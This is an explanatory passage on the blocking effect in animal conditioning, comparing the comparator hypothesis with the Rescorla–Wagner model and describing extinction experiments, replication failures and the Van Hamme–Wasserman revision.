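In *The Comparator Hypothesis* (1988), Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel explained blocking differently. They proposed that the rat does learn that the light goes with the shock, but that at the test the light also reminds the rat of the noise. The rat's response then depends on how the light's direct link to the shock compares in strength with its indirect link through the noise. In a simplified version, both links have a strength of 1, and the response is their difference, which is zero.

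The two theories predict different results if the experimenter afterwards keeps presenting the noise without a shock until the rat no longer fears it. In the comparator account, this weakens the indirect link, so the response to the light should rise towards 1. In the Rescorla–Wagner account, the light's strength is zero and should stay there, because the light is absent during these trials.

Experiments have supported both predictions. In 1999, Aaron Blaisdell, Lisa Gunther and Miller found that extensive extinction of the blocking signal restored the response to the blocked one. The same year, Peter Holland reported no such recovery for either blocking or overshadowing, where two signals trained together from the start weaken each other. Blocking is also less reliable than textbooks suggest. Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to produce it in rodents in *The Elusive Nature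 of the Blocking Effect* (2016).

Even a clear recovery wouldn't prove that the rat had learned about the light earlier, because extinction is itself further training. In 1994, Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed that an absent signal's strength can change in the opposite direction to the strengths of the signals that are present. If the noise has a strength of 1 and no shock follows, the residual is −1, so an absent light with a learning rate of −0.1 would gain 0.1. The rat could therefore first learn to respond to the light during extinction. In a neural network, a researcher can avoid this ambiguity by silencing the winning circuit while keeping all the weights fixed.
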